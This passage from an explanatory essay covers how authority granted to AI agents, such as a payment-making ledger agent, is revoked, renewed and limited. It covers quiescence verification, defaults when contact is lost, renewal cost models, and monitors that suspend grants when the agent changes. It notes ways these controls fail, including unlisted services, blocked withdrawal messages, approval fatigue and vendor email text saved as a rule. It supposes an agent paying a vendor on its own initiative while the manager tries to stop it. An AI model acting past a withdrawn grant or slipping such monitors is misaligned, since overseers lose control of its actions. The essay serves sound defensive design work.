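A verifier then gives one of three verdicts. *Quiescent* means that the evidence is complete and no old authority can still take effect within the listed systems. *Not quiescent* means that the verifier has found something still open, such as a queued payment. *Indeterminate* means that evidence is missing or contradictory. If something is known to be open and evidence is also missing, the verdict is *not quiescent*. A timeout never counts as success. By this standard, the Sixth Fleet would have treated its warning to the USS Liberty as undelivered until the ship acknowledged it.

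Work that also has independent authorization can continue if the system switches it to a current grant that doesn't depend on epoch 7. The switch must happen in one recorded step and must not change what the work does. The verdict doesn't mean that every program has stopped or that anyone has reversed earlier payments.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases. In the most informative ones, a separate program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the action anyway. The action went through in both cases with only a cancellation and in the one case with a new epoch but no barrier. It failed in both cases with a new epoch and a barrier. The barrier also worked after a restart and against a program that had loaded the old records before the change. Since the action was scheduled before any of these steps, the comparison shows that the barrier stopped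 it.

All 17 cases ended as expected, and a separately written checker confirmed every result. The checker also rejected 44 altered records, even though the testers had recalculated the digital fingerprints that would otherwise have exposed the changes. But the test ran locally with dummy actions, without outside services or real payments. It shows that the code follows the design, but not how many real services could meet the design's requirements.

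The protocol makes eleven assumptions, which together are demanding. Nine support the claim that a quiescent verdict is never false, and the other two are needed to guarantee that one eventually comes. The hardest to satisfy is probably that the fixed list covers every service the old authority could reach. A company that lets agents connect new tools during a task could easily leave one off the list, and the verifier might then declare the system quiescent while that service still had a payment pending.

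A service on the list may offer no way to inspect or block pending work. Zhu and Wang prove that no outside observer can always tell whether such a service has a payment pending, because it can look exactly the same either way. The verdict then has to be indeterminate, perhaps permanently, but the manager at least knows which bank to call.

### Three defaults when contact is lost

An agent that can't reach the manager can't confirm whether its grant is still current. It can stop, continue within the last grant it received, or do what it thinks the manager would want.

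During the Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command chose the first option for its bombers. Under "positive control", crews could take off on a warning that might be false and fly toward their targets as far as a set point, where they turned back unless they received a coded order to go on. This let commanders get the planes off the ground before an attack hit their bases without committing the country to war, but a failed radio link could also stop a genuine order from getting through. President Eisenhower's predelegation took the opposite approach to that risk, making loss of contact with Washington one of the conditions that allowed the commanders who held it to attack.

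Stopping is a sensible default for the ledger agent's payments too, but the company has to define what stopping means. If the agent has sent the money but not yet entered it in the books, stopping then leaves the accounts wrong. It should record what it has done and start nothing new.

In the testing method of Wang and colleagues, a required check with an unknown result never counts as passed. The system refers the question to a reviewer with the authority to decide, if there is one. If the question can wait, the system holds the action and records a deadline, what would let the action resume, and what to do if the deadline passes. Without a deadline, an agent could wait indefinitely.

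Letting an agent continue under its last grant works well for reading invoices and matching them to delivery records. A lease limits how long the agent can continue, because the agent stops when the lease expires. The term can differ by action, so the company might let the agent read for several hours without contact but require a fresh check before each payment.

The third option is what armies expect of an officer who knows the commander's intent. But a ledger agent acting on the goal of paying every vendor on time might pay the printing firm while the manager was trying to stop that payment. Initiative makes more sense when waiting is more dangerous than acting, as when an agent that guards a network sees an attack in progress. Even then, the grant can specify the emergency action in advance, such as disconnecting one server, so that the agent has less to guess.

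An attacker who can cut the connection can also exploit either choice. If agents stop when they lose contact, the attacker can delay payments. If they continue, the attacker can keep a withdrawn grant in use by blocking the withdrawal message, which is worse when money is involved.

### How often to renew

Surapani and colleagues argue for checking authority at every tool call instead of relying on a broad approval given at the start of the task. This makes agents less likely to act on outdated authority, but each check takes time, and work stops whenever the authorization service fails. Google's services have to deny access when they cannot get an answer from Zanzibar, Google's authorization system. Pang and colleagues reported that Zanzibar's availability stayed above 99.999% over three years, which allows at most about five minutes of failure a year. A company whose authorization service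 worked 99% of the time would be without it for more than three and a half days a year.

A simple model shows how the best interval depends on the cost of renewing. Suppose each renewal costs $c$, the principal changes the grant $\lambda$ times an hour on average, and stale authority does $h$ dollars of damage per hour. With a renewal every $L$ hours, a change waits $L/2$ hours on average before the agent learns of it. The total cost per hour is then

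$$C(L) = \frac{c}{L} + \frac{\lambda h L}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad L^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}} .$$

Suppose the manager changes the grant once every 160 working hours and an hour of stale authority costs $600. If software renews the grant for a tenth of a cent each time, the best renewal interval is about 83 seconds. If the manager has to approve each renewal and the interruption costs $2, the best interval is about an hour. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why software should normally handle renewal by checking whether the manager has changed anything, and should involve the manager only when there is something to decide. The model assumes that damage builds up steadily, so it does not suit a single large payment, which should be checked separately.

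The $2 figure leaves out approval fatigue. A manager who approves the same request every ten minutes does so 48 times in an eight-hour day, and may stop reading the requests and approve the next one even if it is different. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists this fatigue among the drawbacks of grants that are too narrow but doesn't measure it.

### When the agent itself has changed

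A grant can be current even though the agent holding it has changed since the manager approved it. The company may have replaced the ledger agent's model, or the agent may have saved a lesson such as "the printing firm's invoices are always correct". Zhang and Zhang propose deciding at the outset which changes should leave a grant valid. They distinguish six kinds of change, all of which could occur in the payment run.

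| Kind of change | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Control state | The company gives the ledger agent a new model |
| Capability | The agent gains a tool for foreign transfers |
| Delegation | It starts a helper |
| Task phase | The work moves from drafting payments to making them |
| Trust context | Text from a vendor's email becomes a saved rule |
| Enforcement | Someone turns off the approval check |

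A change of phase can matter even if the agent is exactly the same as before, because the next action has different consequences.

In their scheme, a grant includes a *transition envelope*, which lists the kinds of change it can survive. If any other change occurs, a monitor outside the agent suspends the grant before the next protected action, even an action that the grant would otherwise allow. The grant also has a fixed ceiling $B$, the set of effects it can ever permit. If the system proposes to give the agent the authority $P_t^{\text{prop}}$ at time $t$, the agent gets only

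$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B .$$

Below the ceiling, the system can reduce the agent's authority freely but needs evidence to increase it. A record of correct payments might be enough to let the ledger agent handle larger invoices. Only the user can raise the ceiling, because the agent may have produced the evidence that favors it.

Simpler rules have obvious faults. If a company tied the grant to an exact digital fingerprint of the agent, any trivial update would cancel it. Tying the grant to the agent's list of tools would miss a new model, a saved rule or a change of phase.

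Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to the agent cannot make its effects exceed the ceilings users have set. The proof assumes that every protected action passes through the monitor and that the monitor has complete information about what the action could do. The second condition could fail without anyone noticing, for instance if a supplier changed how a tool works but kept its name. Zhang and Zhang have not yet tested how often grants go stale in this way, or how often their scheme would suspend one needlessly. Users also have to choose the ceilings, and a ceiling that is too high offers little protection.

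Compaction is a difficult case for any such list because each new summary changes the text that guides the agent. Suspending the grant at every compaction would repeatedly interrupt long tasks. A practical envelope might allow compaction only if software attaches the user's limits to the new summary.

Replacing an agent's model requires more caution. Wang and colleagues hold that new software in a role does not automatically receive the old software's authority. The manager could let an upgraded ledger agent read invoices under the existing grant, but approve it again before it makes any payments.
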